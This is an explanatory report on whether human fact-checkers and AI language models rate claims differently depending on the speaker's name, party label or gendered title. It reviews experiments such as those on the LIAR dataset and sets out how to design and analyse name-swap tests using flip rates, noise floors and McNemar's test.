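Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The sample contained 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 *Post* checks of statements by the 2016 presidential candidates, with only 77 statements in common (Lee et al., *Matching claims appendix*, 2023). The two organisations agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but less well on statements in between.

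Lim's working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.52 is about halfway. Lim considered this too low by the usual standards of social science.

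Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about PolitiFact and Snopes. Among checks published from January 2016 to August 2022, they found 749 claims that both sites had covered. The sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues examined the other 228 by hand and attributed 98 disagreements to the sites' different rating scales, 59 to a difference in focus and 57 to claims that were similar but not identical. Nearly all of the remaining 14 were due to timing, and only one was a real contradiction.

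The two studies' results differ partly because they compared different kinds of claims. Lim looked at candidates' campaign statements, which are often ambiguous. Lee and colleagues included any claim that both sites had checked, and Snopes covers many scams and miscaptioned pictures, which are probably easier to agree on.

They also measured agreement differently. If two organisations each rated 80% of claims false at random, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but their kappa would be zero. A raw figure of 69.6% isn't directly comparable with a kappa of 0.52.

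Errors by claim-matching software would have the opposite effect, making the two sites seem to disagree more than they do. Lim used human raters to match claims, while Lee and colleagues used software that compared wording. When they tried the software on Lim's data, a quarter of the pairs it matched weren't the same claim.

The biggest difference is that Lee and colleagues explained away nearly all the disagreements before arriving at their figure of one contradiction. Some of those disagreements are relevant to whether a speaker's name affects ratings. For example, Snopes gave a rating of False to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise, while PolitiFact rated a similar claim Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. Lee and colleagues count this as a difference in focus. But a fact-checker has to decide how much credit to give a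 false claim for the bit of truth behind it, and the speaker's name could easily influence that decision.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that names have no effect on verdicts. Both organisations generally know who is speaking, and they would agree if both were too hard on the same politician. Wang's quality check on LIAR has a similar weakness, because anyone doing it sees PolitiFact's reasoning before forming an opinion. The check involved reading PolitiFact's reports on 200 statements to see whether the verdicts seemed right, and it gave a kappa of 0.82.

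### The same statement with and without Trump's name

A better test is to show people the same words with and without the speaker's name. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues did this before the 2016 presidential election, in *Processing political misinformation* (2017). They asked Americans how much they believed true and false statements Trump had made on the campaign trail, and named him as the speaker for only some participants. Republicans who supported Trump believed the statements more when they were attributed to him, and Democrats believed them less.

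The researchers then told participants which statements were false. Trump's supporters believed those statements less afterwards, but they didn't change how they planned to vote. This is evidence against the assumption that voters abandon politicians who are caught making false statements.

Participants reported their level of belief without doing any research. A professional who spends a day reading documents may be much less affected by the speaker's name, though in an Austrian experiment party labels influenced even people whose task was to classify political statements. The effects on the two sides would partly cancel out in a politically mixed group, but not in a newsroom where most people had the same politics.

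### LIAR's track-record field

LIAR gives classifiers the speaker's track record directly, as counts of the speaker's ratings in every grade except True. The counts include the statement being rated, so researchers have to subtract it, as Wang advises.

Subtracting a statement's own verdict from the speaker's totals still leaves the verdict recoverable. Mitt Romney's record shows 32 False statements and 58 Half True ones. After the subtraction, each of his False statements has a False count of 31, and each of his Half True statements has a Half True count of 57. A flexible classifier can learn Romney's usual totals from the training examples and then detect which count is lower by one. If none is, the statement was True, because the record doesn't count True verdicts. Counting only verdicts that PolitiFact had published before the statement would avoid this, but LIAR has no date field.

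Classifiers do poorly without the track record. In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025) trained nine kinds of classifier on the wording alone, and the best chose the correct label out of six 26.2% of the time. Some had practically memorised the training data. One correctly labelled 99.8% of its training statements but 25.7% of new ones.

Adding the record didn't help Wang's network, but it helped later ones a great deal. *To trust a LIAR* (Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers that used the text, the record or both.

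| What the classifier used | Accuracy on LIAR's six labels |
|---|---|
| Text only | 27–28% |
| Track record only | 44.6% |
| Text and track record | 47–49% |
| Track record and shuffled text | 45–46% |

For the last row, they shuffled the statements in the training data, so that each record and label came with somebody else's words. Accuracy fell by only about one to four percentage points, so the text contributed very little. They don't mention subtracting the current statement from the counts, so some of the accuracy may come from its label leaking through them. On LIAR2, the track record alone gives 50.6% accuracy and the statement alone 32.0%.

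Mifsud and colleagues also tested the record-only classifier on statements that went against their speakers' records. It gave the label False to all 36 true or mostly true statements by speakers with bad records. It gave the label Mostly True to 182 of the 188 statements by speakers with good records that PolitiFact had put in its three lowest grades. The classifier was bound to fail this test because it sees only the record, but it scores far better on LIAR than any of the classifiers that read only the text.

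The classifiers that took the text as input didn't seem to account for its meaning. They correctly labelled "One out of every four homeless people on our streets is a veteran" as True, but still labelled it True when the researchers changed "is a veteran" to "is not a veteran".

Large language models contain far more information about the world than these classifiers do, and users rarely give them a table of past ratings. But PolitiFact has a public page for each politician it checks, so a language model may have learned much the same record from its training text.

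## How to test for the effect by swapping names

Suppose an AI fact-checker rates 60% of Republicans' claims false and 45% of Democrats'. The gap doesn't show that the system is biased, because the parties made different claims. Tim Graham's count of PolitiFact's verdicts, published in The Daily Signal in 2025, has the same problem.

A name-swap test compares a model's verdicts on the same claim, such as Kitzhaber's about Oregon's trade, when it is attributed to different people. If the model consistently doubts claims more when they are attributed to one person, the attribution must be the cause.

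### The precedent in hiring experiments

Economists use a similar method to look for discrimination by employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each with a very white-sounding or very African American-sounding name. They sent about 5,000 résumés to 1,300 advertisements, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

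Researchers can give a language model exactly the same claim under two names and compare the verdicts claim by claim, because the model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one. An employer who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, so résumé experiments have to compare averages over many résumés.

A name conveys several things at once to an employer or a model. "Bernie Sanders" suggests a party, an age, a state and decades of public positions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two names for each group of patients, to separate the effect of the group from the effect of a particular name. A test for the effect of party likewise needs several politicians from each party, or a label without a name, such as "a Republican senator".

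### Choosing the claims

A good test claim is one that either speaker could have made. Otherwise the mismatch between the words and the speaker may affect the model's answer. For example, the model might answer "false" because it classifies the quotation as fake.

Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, ran into this problem with 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They had the model gpt-oss-20b role-play various citizens and measured whether it supported each post, not whether it rated the post as true. They showed it every post under each leader's name in turn and with no author. In one post, the opposition leader Alberto Núñez Feijóo mocks the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, for boasting about jobs and growth. They replaced Sánchez's name in the text with a placeholder, but the post still made little sense under his name.

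A keyword search flagged 46% of the posts as implausible under at least one name, which Yeste and colleagues consider an underestimate. Support fell most under the implausible names. They couldn't tell whether the model was biased against the politician or reacting to the mismatch between name and post, partly because the implausible and plausible pairings used different posts.

They kept these pairings because removing them would have left too few posts, but they reported the results separately. AlDahoul and Zaki were stricter and used party labels only on politically neutral claims, 552 of them in the main comparison. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the partisan claims that people are most likely to argue about. A compromise would be to have people rate beforehand how plausible each claim would sound coming from each speaker.

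Researchers also need to remove references to the speaker from the statements. *Unequal Verdicts* (Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) tested whether six models gave different true/false verdicts on 8,243 LIAR statements when the speaker's job title was male, female or neutral. It excluded statements that revealed the speaker's gender but kept some first-person ones, such as "Everything I have said (on the campaign trail) has been factually accurate". GPT-4.1 Mini rated that statement false when it came from a "Former President" or a "Former Male President" and true when it came from a "Former Female President". The United States has never had a female president, so it isn't clear whose campaign statements the model was judging in the last case.

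Words such as "this year" and "our state" cause similar trouble, so the researcher can drop claims that contain them or write the date and place into the text.

### Writing the attribution

The two attributions should differ only in the feature under test. Comparing "Barack Obama, former president" with "a Republican candidate" changes the person, the office and the party at once. The attributions should also have the same format and position in the prompt.

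AlDahoul and Zaki tried two formats for an account's details, a profile card ("Occupation: Service worker") and a natural biography ("Line cook in Columbus"). In one model, the training effect they were studying appeared with the biography but not with the card. A test that uses only one format may therefore miss an effect.

The model also has to recognise the speakers. Before their experiment, Yeste and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b about each Spanish leader, two invented politicians and a meaningless code. It recognised the leaders and named their parties every time, and never reported recognising the invented names. Without a check like this, a null result for an obscure state legislator might mean only that the model did not recognise the name.

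The blind condition, in which the model sees the claim with no speaker, helps show which name is responsible for a difference. Suppose a model rates 50% of claims false in the blind condition, 50% under a Democrat's name and 53% under a Republican's. The difference then seems to come from extra doubt about the Republican. If the blind figure were 53% instead, the difference would seem to come from extra trust in the Democrat.

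However, leaving out the name removes the speaker as well as the speaker's politics. All three leaders' names lowered support in the Spanish experiment, perhaps because the model treated any signed post as partisan. Adding a condition with an invented name would help separate the effect of having a named speaker from the effect of a particular one. The comparison between the two real names is still the main evidence.

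### Repeating runs and fixing the analysis

Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on identical prompts. AlDahoul and Zaki submitted their verdict prompts to three Claude models twice, although they hadn't planned the second run. Between the two runs, 3–4% of verdicts changed even though the prompts were the same.

This background rate of change is called the noise floor. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for AI systems making medical decisions. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each on their main model, and two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. It also varied by type of decision, so a researcher can't reuse a noise floor measured on another model or task.

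Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't always make a model's answers consistent. It eliminated inconsistency in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer. But gpt-oss-20b, which they reached through an online service, still gave inconsistent answers on 2.3% of comparisons. A shared server can round calculations slightly differently depending on what other requests it is handling.

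Temperature zero can also misrepresent what users see. Suppose that, at the usual setting, a model rates a claim false 49% of the time under one name and 51% under another. At temperature zero it would always give the more likely answer, so the verdict would change with the name. A shift from 60% to 90% would not change the verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend testing at the settings of the system people use. They also recommend running the conditions in random order, because companies can update a model without announcing it.

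The researcher should decide how to analyse the results before seeing them, including which claims to drop, which measure is primary and what to do when a model refuses to answer. Chalehchaleh and colleagues excluded any statement for which a model gave an invalid answer under any version of the title, which removed 7.18% of the statements for one model, Phi-4. If a model refused more often under one politician's name, dropping those claims would hide a difference in treatment.

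AlDahoul and Zaki wrote their decision rules before each study and stored them in dated files with checksums, short codes that reveal any later change. They also tested their exploratory findings on new claims. They didn't register the rules publicly, so outsiders have less assurance than a public registry would give.

### Flip rate and net directional effect

Let N be the number of claims. Let b be the number that the model rates true under speaker A and false under speaker B, and let c be the number that change the other way. Then

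flip rate = (b + c) / N

net directional effect = (b − c) / N.

The flip rate measures how often the verdict changes when the names are swapped. The net directional effect shows which speaker the changes disadvantage, and a positive value means it is B. It equals the share of claims rated false under B minus the share rated false under A, because claims whose verdict doesn't change add equally to both shares.

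The share of verdicts that change can be very different from the net effect. When Chalehchaleh and colleagues switched job titles from male to female, 23.6% of Llama-3.2 3B's verdicts changed. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net effect of 2.2 percentage points against men. They ran each model five times but didn't report how often verdicts changed between identical prompts, so a large part of the 23.6% could be noise.

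For systems with more than two verdicts, a researcher also needs to report how the verdicts change. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) separates reversals between "supports" and "refutes" from changes to or from "not enough information". On a six-grade scale like PolitiFact's, a researcher can report how many grades the verdicts move on average.

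### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher gives a model the same 1,000 claims twice, first labeled "Democrat" and then labeled "Republican".

| | True as "Republican" | False as "Republican" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True as "Democrat"** | 450 | 40 | 490 |
| **False as "Democrat"** | 22 | 488 | 510 |
| **Total** | 472 | 528 | 1,000 |

Changing "Democrat" to "Republican" in 1,000 claims turns 40 verdicts from true to false and 22 from false to true. The flip rate is therefore 62 in 1,000, or 6.2%. The net effect is 18 more verdicts of false than before, or 1.8 percentage points against the Republican label.

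If the label made no difference, each of the 62 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 22)² / 62 = 5.23.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 (0.03 by an exact calculation), meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.3 points. This is fairly good evidence that the label matters, but the estimate of how much it matters is very imprecise.

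Suppose the model also changes its verdict on 5% of claims when given the same prompt twice. Noise alone would then produce about 50 flips in 1,000 claims, so most of the 62 are probably noise. Reporting that party labels change 6% of verdicts would be badly misleading. But random noise would produce about 25 flips in each direction, so it doesn't easily explain a split of 40 to 22.

### Why a low flip rate doesn't show fairness

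It is tempting to conclude that a name has no effect if the flip rate is no higher than the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. Suppose that a model rates a claim false with probability p under speaker A and q under speaker B. The chance that one verdict under each name will differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The chance that two verdicts under the same name will differ is 2p(1 − p) for A and 2q(1 − q) for B. Rearranging the first expression gives

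chance of a flip = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)².

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the noise floors are 0.50 and 0.48, for an average of 0.49, and the chance of a flip is 0.50. Changing the name raises the probability of a "false" verdict by ten percentage points, but the flip rate is only one point above the average noise floor. The net directional effect is the full ten points. The formula also shows why the researcher should measure the noise floor under both names.

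Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on decisions such as hiring and lending. About 5% of decisions changed when they altered only punctuation or replaced a word with a synonym. An average of 2.2% changed when they altered names and other demographic details, and they took this as a sign that the models' safeguards against demographic bias broadly work. That may be right, but a rate lower than the one for trivial edits can't establish it. They would need to know whether the changed decisions mostly hurt one group.

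Effects can also be too small to change a verdict. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. With Qwen3-32B, swapping the person's gender changed only 0.7% more answers than rewording did. But the model's probabilities shifted consistently towards "nurse" when the biography described a woman instead of a man. Researchers should therefore record probabilities if a model provides them. If not, they can ask for a rating from 0 to 100, as AlDahoul and Zaki did.

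### Irrelevant details as a noise floor

Repeating a prompt doesn't show how small changes in wording affect the model's answers, and every name swap changes the wording. In a test of 919 medical questions, Yang and colleagues found that changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while rewording a sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be due to chance.

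In a test of two Llama models answering questions about where patients should get care, changing the patient's gender or the style of the text had a larger effect than rerunning the prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons. Twelve of those 14 effects no longer stood out when compared with the effect of rewording the text. The size of the edit also matters. On one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the rewording changed more of the text. A researcher who replaces one word to change the party should therefore compare the result with other one-word changes.

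Even the order of the possible answers can change a model's decision. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), rerunning a test of social bias changed only 0.52% of decisions, but reversing the order of the options changed 38–73% of them on some models. If a prompt ends with "True or False?", the researcher should either keep that order for every name or run both orders for every name.

Reactions to wording, unlike random variation between runs, may favour one side. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) examined AI systems that judge whether text is biased, adding noise that left the text's meaning unchanged. It counted changes from "neutral" to "biased" separately from changes the other way, to test whether they were equally common. The same check is useful in a name-swap test. A significant McNemar result shows that the model reacts differently to two strings of text, but politics may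 not be the cause.

AlDahoul and Zaki handled this by giving their invented posters irrelevant details, such as a star sign and a favourite colour. A poster's star sign has no bearing on whether their claim about slot machines is true. If changing it shifts verdicts as much as changing the poster's political party does, the party result isn't convincing.

They used these details most systematically to study how training changes a model. A model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji shifted during training by as much as its reaction to the poster's job, the effect they were looking for. To allow for this, they took colour, star sign, season and pet and divided the options for each into two pairs in every possible way. This produced 12 meaningless comparisons. From the results they estimated a drift:

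drift² = average squared change − average squared standard error,

or zero if the answer is negative. The subtraction removes the variation that a limited number of claims would produce anyway. They then replaced the usual standard error, SE, with √(SE² + drift²).

As an invented example, suppose the effect of a job is 0.020, with a standard error of 0.008. The usual 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.036, which excludes zero. If the drift is also 0.008, the interval widens to run from −0.002 to 0.042. It now includes zero, so the effect no longer counts as established.

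### Checking that the test can find an effect

A name-swap test can show no effect either because the model treats speakers equally or because it can't do the task. For example, a model that answers "false" to every claim has a flip rate of zero because its answer never changes when the name does.

AlDahoul and Zaki therefore required each model whose probabilities they studied to show some minimum ability to tell true claims from false ones in the blind condition. Their threshold was low, corresponding in the simplest case to giving a typical false claim a 60% probability of being false and a typical true claim 40%. They also required "True" and "False" together to account for at least half of the probability of the next word, since otherwise they would be comparing two answers that the model was unlikely to give.

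AlDahoul and Zaki's other check was a positive control, a change that should move the verdict. They required the model to doubt a poster more when the account showed two earlier posts rated false. Five of the 11 models they tried failed at least one of the three checks. Some of these had produced plausible-looking effects that they could easily have reported as findings.

The positive control has to use the same measure as the main test. All seven commercial models passed it on ratings or probabilities, but three failed it on one-word verdicts, which barely changed with the poster's record. If those verdicts don't change with the party label either, it is hard to tell whether the models followed the fact-checkers' rule of ignoring who made a claim or simply missed the account details.

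A direct question can show whether a model has picked up the swapped detail. After swapping patients' genders, Yang and colleagues asked two Llama models "Is this patient male?" and found that 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's changed. A researcher testing party labels could similarly ask which party the speaker belongs to. If the model answers correctly but its verdicts don't change, the lack of change isn't because it missed the label.

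Even a model that passes may leave little room for a name to affect its verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini labelled 68–70% of true claims false when AlDahoul and Zaki showed them no account. A name that increased doubt could change their verdicts only on the minority of claims they would otherwise have called true.

### Too few claims and too many tests

The number of claims needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

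N = 7.85 × flip rate / (net effect)².

With the 6.2% flip rate of the worked example, this gives the following numbers.

| True net effect | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 540 |
| 1.8 points | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 4,900 |
| 0.5 points | 19,500 |

So the invented experiment with 1,000 claims was rather small for detecting an effect of 1.8 points. Even a test on all 12,836 statements in LIAR would have only about a 62% chance of detecting an effect of half a point, if it used a model this noisy and collected one verdict per name.

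Running each claim several times reduces noise, but it doesn't create new claims. Suppose the researcher ran the worked example five times, got the same results each time and counted them as 5,000 separate claims. The flip counts would be 200 and 110, and the McNemar statistic would rise from 5.23 to 26, even though the test still covered only 1,000 claims. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this by combining the runs for each case before testing for an effect.

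In a small test, random variation can look like an effect of the changed description. Their pilot used four medical cases with six decisions on each. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions, but repeating the identical description changed 5.

Testing many models or politicians makes false positives more likely. If seven models have no bias at all, the chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect at the 5% level is about 30%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With seven models, the p-value has to be below about 0.007, so the 0.02 in the worked example wouldn't be enough. AlDahoul and Zaki used this correction, and one of their results changed when they added a seventh model. GPT-4o's interval just excluded zero with six models and just included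 it with seven.

The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when there are hundreds of tests. With 330 tests, Basu and Chakraborty instead limited the expected share of false positives among the effects they reported. Kline and colleagues also held that share to 5% in their study of employers and identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, so about one of the 23 might be a mistake.

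### Confusing the name with the topic

Politicians talk about different subjects, and a model may react to the subject. In the Spanish experiment, gpt-oss-20b gave Sánchez's posts an average support of 0.47 without any names, on a scale from −1 to 1, and gave those of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox, −0.35. This gap of 0.82 is several times larger than the average effect of any leader's name. A researcher who compared posts under their real authors' names could have mistaken it for a reaction to the names. Yeste and colleagues compared each post only with itself, so the gap did not affect their estimates of the names' effect.

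Even when names are swapped, the effect of a name may depend on the topic. All three Spanish leaders' names lowered support most on posts about corruption, so a collection with more of those posts would have produced a larger average effect. Effects can also cancel out. If a model is more likely to rate claims about immigration false when they carry a Democrat's name, and claims about health care false when they carry a Republican's, the net effect over all claims could be zero. Researchers can report results by topic, but they should choose the topics in advance, since each one adds another test.

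### Measures that create effects

Some calculations produce an apparent effect where none exists. AlDahoul and Zaki give an example from their study of training, which made models better at telling true claims from false ones. It seemed reasonable to expect any existing bias to grow in proportion, so they multiplied the bias before training by about 2.5, the factor by which the models had improved, and subtracted the result from the bias after training.

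Suppose that a model's bias is −0.04 both before and after training, where a negative number means leniency towards lower-status posters. The bias hasn't changed. But the rescaled calculation gives

−0.04 − (2.5 × −0.04) = +0.06,

which looks like new suspicion of those posters. Something very similar happened with one of their smaller models. It appeared to show an effect of 0.069 when the actual change was 0.011, and on new claims the change was −0.007. AlDahoul and Zaki now recommend using the raw change as the main result and the rescaled version only as a check.

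Percentages with different denominators can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model rates 100 claims true and 900 false when they are labeled "Democrat". When the same claims are labeled "Republican", 30 verdicts change from true to false and 30 from false to true, so the net directional effect is zero. A researcher could still report that 30% of the true verdicts became false while only 3.3% of the false ones became true, which sounds like strong bias against Republicans.

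## Politicians' names and party labels: what the experiments found

Few large experiments have tested whether current AI models change their true-or-false rating of a claim when it is attributed to a different politician. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks. Some experiments change a party label or a job title instead of a name. Others ask whether the model agrees with a statement, what position the statement takes, or how favourably it describes someone. A model could react to a politician's name in all of these tasks and still fact-check that politician fairly.

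### True/false verdicts under party labels

The experiment closest to a fact-checker's task is in an appendix to AlDahoul and Zaki's study. They showed open models 552 politically neutral claims presented as social-media posts. The poster's biography said "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican", or gave no party. They compared how each model reacted to the labels before and after post-training.

Post-training made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B rate Republican posts as less likely to be true, relative to Democratic ones. The shifts were 0.021 and 0.064 on a probit scale, which stretches out probabilities close to 0 and 1. For a claim the model rates about equally likely to be true or false, these shifts equal roughly 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points. OLMo-2 32B shifted 0.024 in the opposite direction, or about one percentage point.

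These figures are changes, so they don't show which party's posts the finished models rate as less credible. If a model initially rated Democratic posts as less credible by 0.030, a shift of 0.021 against Republicans would still leave a gap of 0.009 against Democrats.

AlDahoul and Zaki give no confidence intervals for the party results, but these can be estimated roughly from their other results. When they measured how a poster's job affected Tülu-3 70B, using 1,792 claims, the 95% interval was about ±0.015. With 552 claims and similar variation, it would be about ±0.026. By that estimate, only the shift of 0.064 is clearly different from zero.

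The researchers also note that the direction of the shift follows the base model, not the training recipe. Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B share a base model and moved the same way. OLMo-2 32B, which shares much of Tülu's recipe, moved the opposite way. The researchers may be right, but three shifts in random directions would produce this pattern a quarter of the time.

Comparing party-labelled posts with posts that name no party doesn't help much in isolating the effect of party. In three model families, posts labelled Democratic got fewer "false" verdicts than posts with no party, but AlDahoul and Zaki point out that the models may have reacted to a poster disclosing something personal. The results also may not apply to politicians, because the labels described social media users, such as a "Proud Republican", rather than officeholders. The claims were neutral too, and party should matter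 least for those. When AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models in October 2026, they varied the poster's job and track record but not the party.

AlDahoul and Zaki cite one project that comes closer to what is needed, a GitHub repository that Zhanar Lamasheva created on 5 October 2026. It swaps party labels on claims from the LIAR dataset. They list it among audits showing that a speaker's party can shift models' judgments, but they don't give its figures.

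### Men's and women's job titles

Chalehchaleh and colleagues also measured true/false verdicts, on 8,243 claims, but varied the sex indicated by the speaker's job title instead of the party. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini rated the claim "illegal immigration costs state taxpayers over $3 billion a year" as true when it was attributed to an "Assemblyman" and false when it was attributed to an "Assemblywoman" or "Assembly Member".

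Depending on the model, 6.5–23.6% of verdicts changed between the male and female titles. Without a baseline for how often verdicts change anyway, it is hard to say how many of these changes had anything to do with sex.

The highest flip rate, 23.6% from Llama-3.2 3B, could be almost entirely noise. If the male title raised the probability of a "false" verdict on every claim by 2.2 percentage points, the model's net effect, the flip rate would exceed the noise floor by only 0.022² ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. The published figures are also consistent with the titles having large effects on many individual claims that mostly cancel out.

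Noise may explain most of the changes in this model's verdicts. Its flip rate was between 23.1% and 23.6% for every pair of titles, whether the change added a sex to a neutral title or replaced one sex with the other. By contrast, GPT-4.1 Mini changed 6.5% of its verdicts when the title switched between male and female, but more than 10% when it switched between a neutral title and either a male or a female one. Either the gendered wording affected its verdicts or the model was less consistent without it.

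Chalehchaleh and colleagues also report that 35% of statements got inconsistent verdicts from Llama-3.2 3B across the three titles. This is higher than 23.6% only because it counts the same result differently. If three true/false verdicts aren't all the same, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so the share of inconsistent statements is always half the sum of the three flip rates.

The net directional effects are better evidence because noise tends to cancel out in them. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model answered "false" under a male title. A negative number means it answered "false" less often.

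| Model | Compared with a female title | Compared with a neutral title |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | +2.3 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | +2.2 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +0.3 (not significant) | not significant |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Claims attributed to a speaker with a male title received up to 23 more "false" verdicts per 1,000 than claims attributed to a speaker with a female title, though in two models they received slightly fewer. The five open models are small, and the researchers ran them in compressed form, so larger models may well behave differently. A party label also gives a model much more information about a speaker's politics than a word like "Assemblywoman" does, so these results can't put an upper limit on the effect of party.

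### Partisan wording without a speaker

A claim's wording can reveal the speaker's politics even when nobody is named. A German who calls coal plants *Dreckschleudern* ("dirt slingers") probably wants to close them. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such words affect true/false verdicts.

Researchers took German claims and replaced one word in each with a harsher or gentler equivalent, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions". Annotators discarded pairs in which the new word changed the facts, leaving 930 of the original 3,677. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, then rated both versions.

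All six models were more likely to answer "false" when a claim contained a judgmental word. Whether the claim's wording leaned left or right mattered much less. Political leaning had a statistically significant effect in only three models, and those effects didn't all favour the same side. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social issues and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Llama 3.3 70B favoured left-leaning wording overall, but favoured right-leaning wording on economic issues when the prompt asked it to be objective.

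The weak political result may be partly due to poor measurement. Five annotators judged whether each new word moved the claim to the left or the right, and they often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With so many doubtful labels, a real preference for one side's vocabulary would look smaller than it is.

Some of the "false" verdicts on judgmental wording may also be reasonable. The annotators' rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as equivalent, but calling a government a puppet adds an accusation that could be false.

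Still, the result matters when comparing verdicts on politicians' real statements. If one party's politicians use more loaded language, a model might rate more of their claims false even when their names have no effect on its verdicts.

### Agreement with statements

Asking a model whether it agrees with a statement is one step further from fact-checking, because people can agree with opinions as well as facts. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 agreement ratings from four models: o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. The models had written the 4,800 statements themselves, on 24 topics including lockdowns, healthcare and the war in Ukraine. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", a person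 from France, China or the United States, or an AI model.

When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% regardless of which model had written the statements. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2 points. It fell by only 2.6 points in o3-mini, and Mistral's 4.5-point drop could have been chance. On international relations, agreement fell by 24.4 points in DeepSeek Reasoner and 14.2 points in Grok 2.

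In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China.

Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal, publicly funded healthcare also fell, from 95% to 0%, when the author changed from "a person" to "a person from the USA". Its stated reason was that the statement didn't fit the American healthcare system. These are single examples the researchers picked out, but they suggest that bias against China isn't the whole explanation. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person than with unattributed ones.

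Germani and Spitale think the models assume that people share their government's position and then judge the statement from that position. If so, the models are judging whether the statement fits its author, although they were asked whether it is convincing.

The size of these drops is weak evidence about true/false verdicts, since a fact-checker can't settle whether Taiwan ought to be independent. But a fact-checking model could make the same kind of mistake by rating a claim false because it sounds out of character for the speaker. That would be especially unfair to politicians who admit a fact that is awkward for their own side. A name-swap test limited to claims that either speaker might make wouldn't detect this mistake, so researchers would need to test out-of-character claims separately.

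### Party names and positions on immigration

In a 2018 experiment, Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer asked ten people to label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. The researchers removed references to the real party and randomly added the name of one of four parties or none, so a statement might begin "We Greens" or just "We".

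Adding the Greens' name made people 22 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive. Adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) made them more likely to label it negative. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with four models that are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions. This time the centrist parties' names also affected the labels. The Greens' name raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 points, and the centre-left Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7. The FPÖ's name lowered it by 15.9 points, and the centre-right People's Party's name also made the labels more negative.

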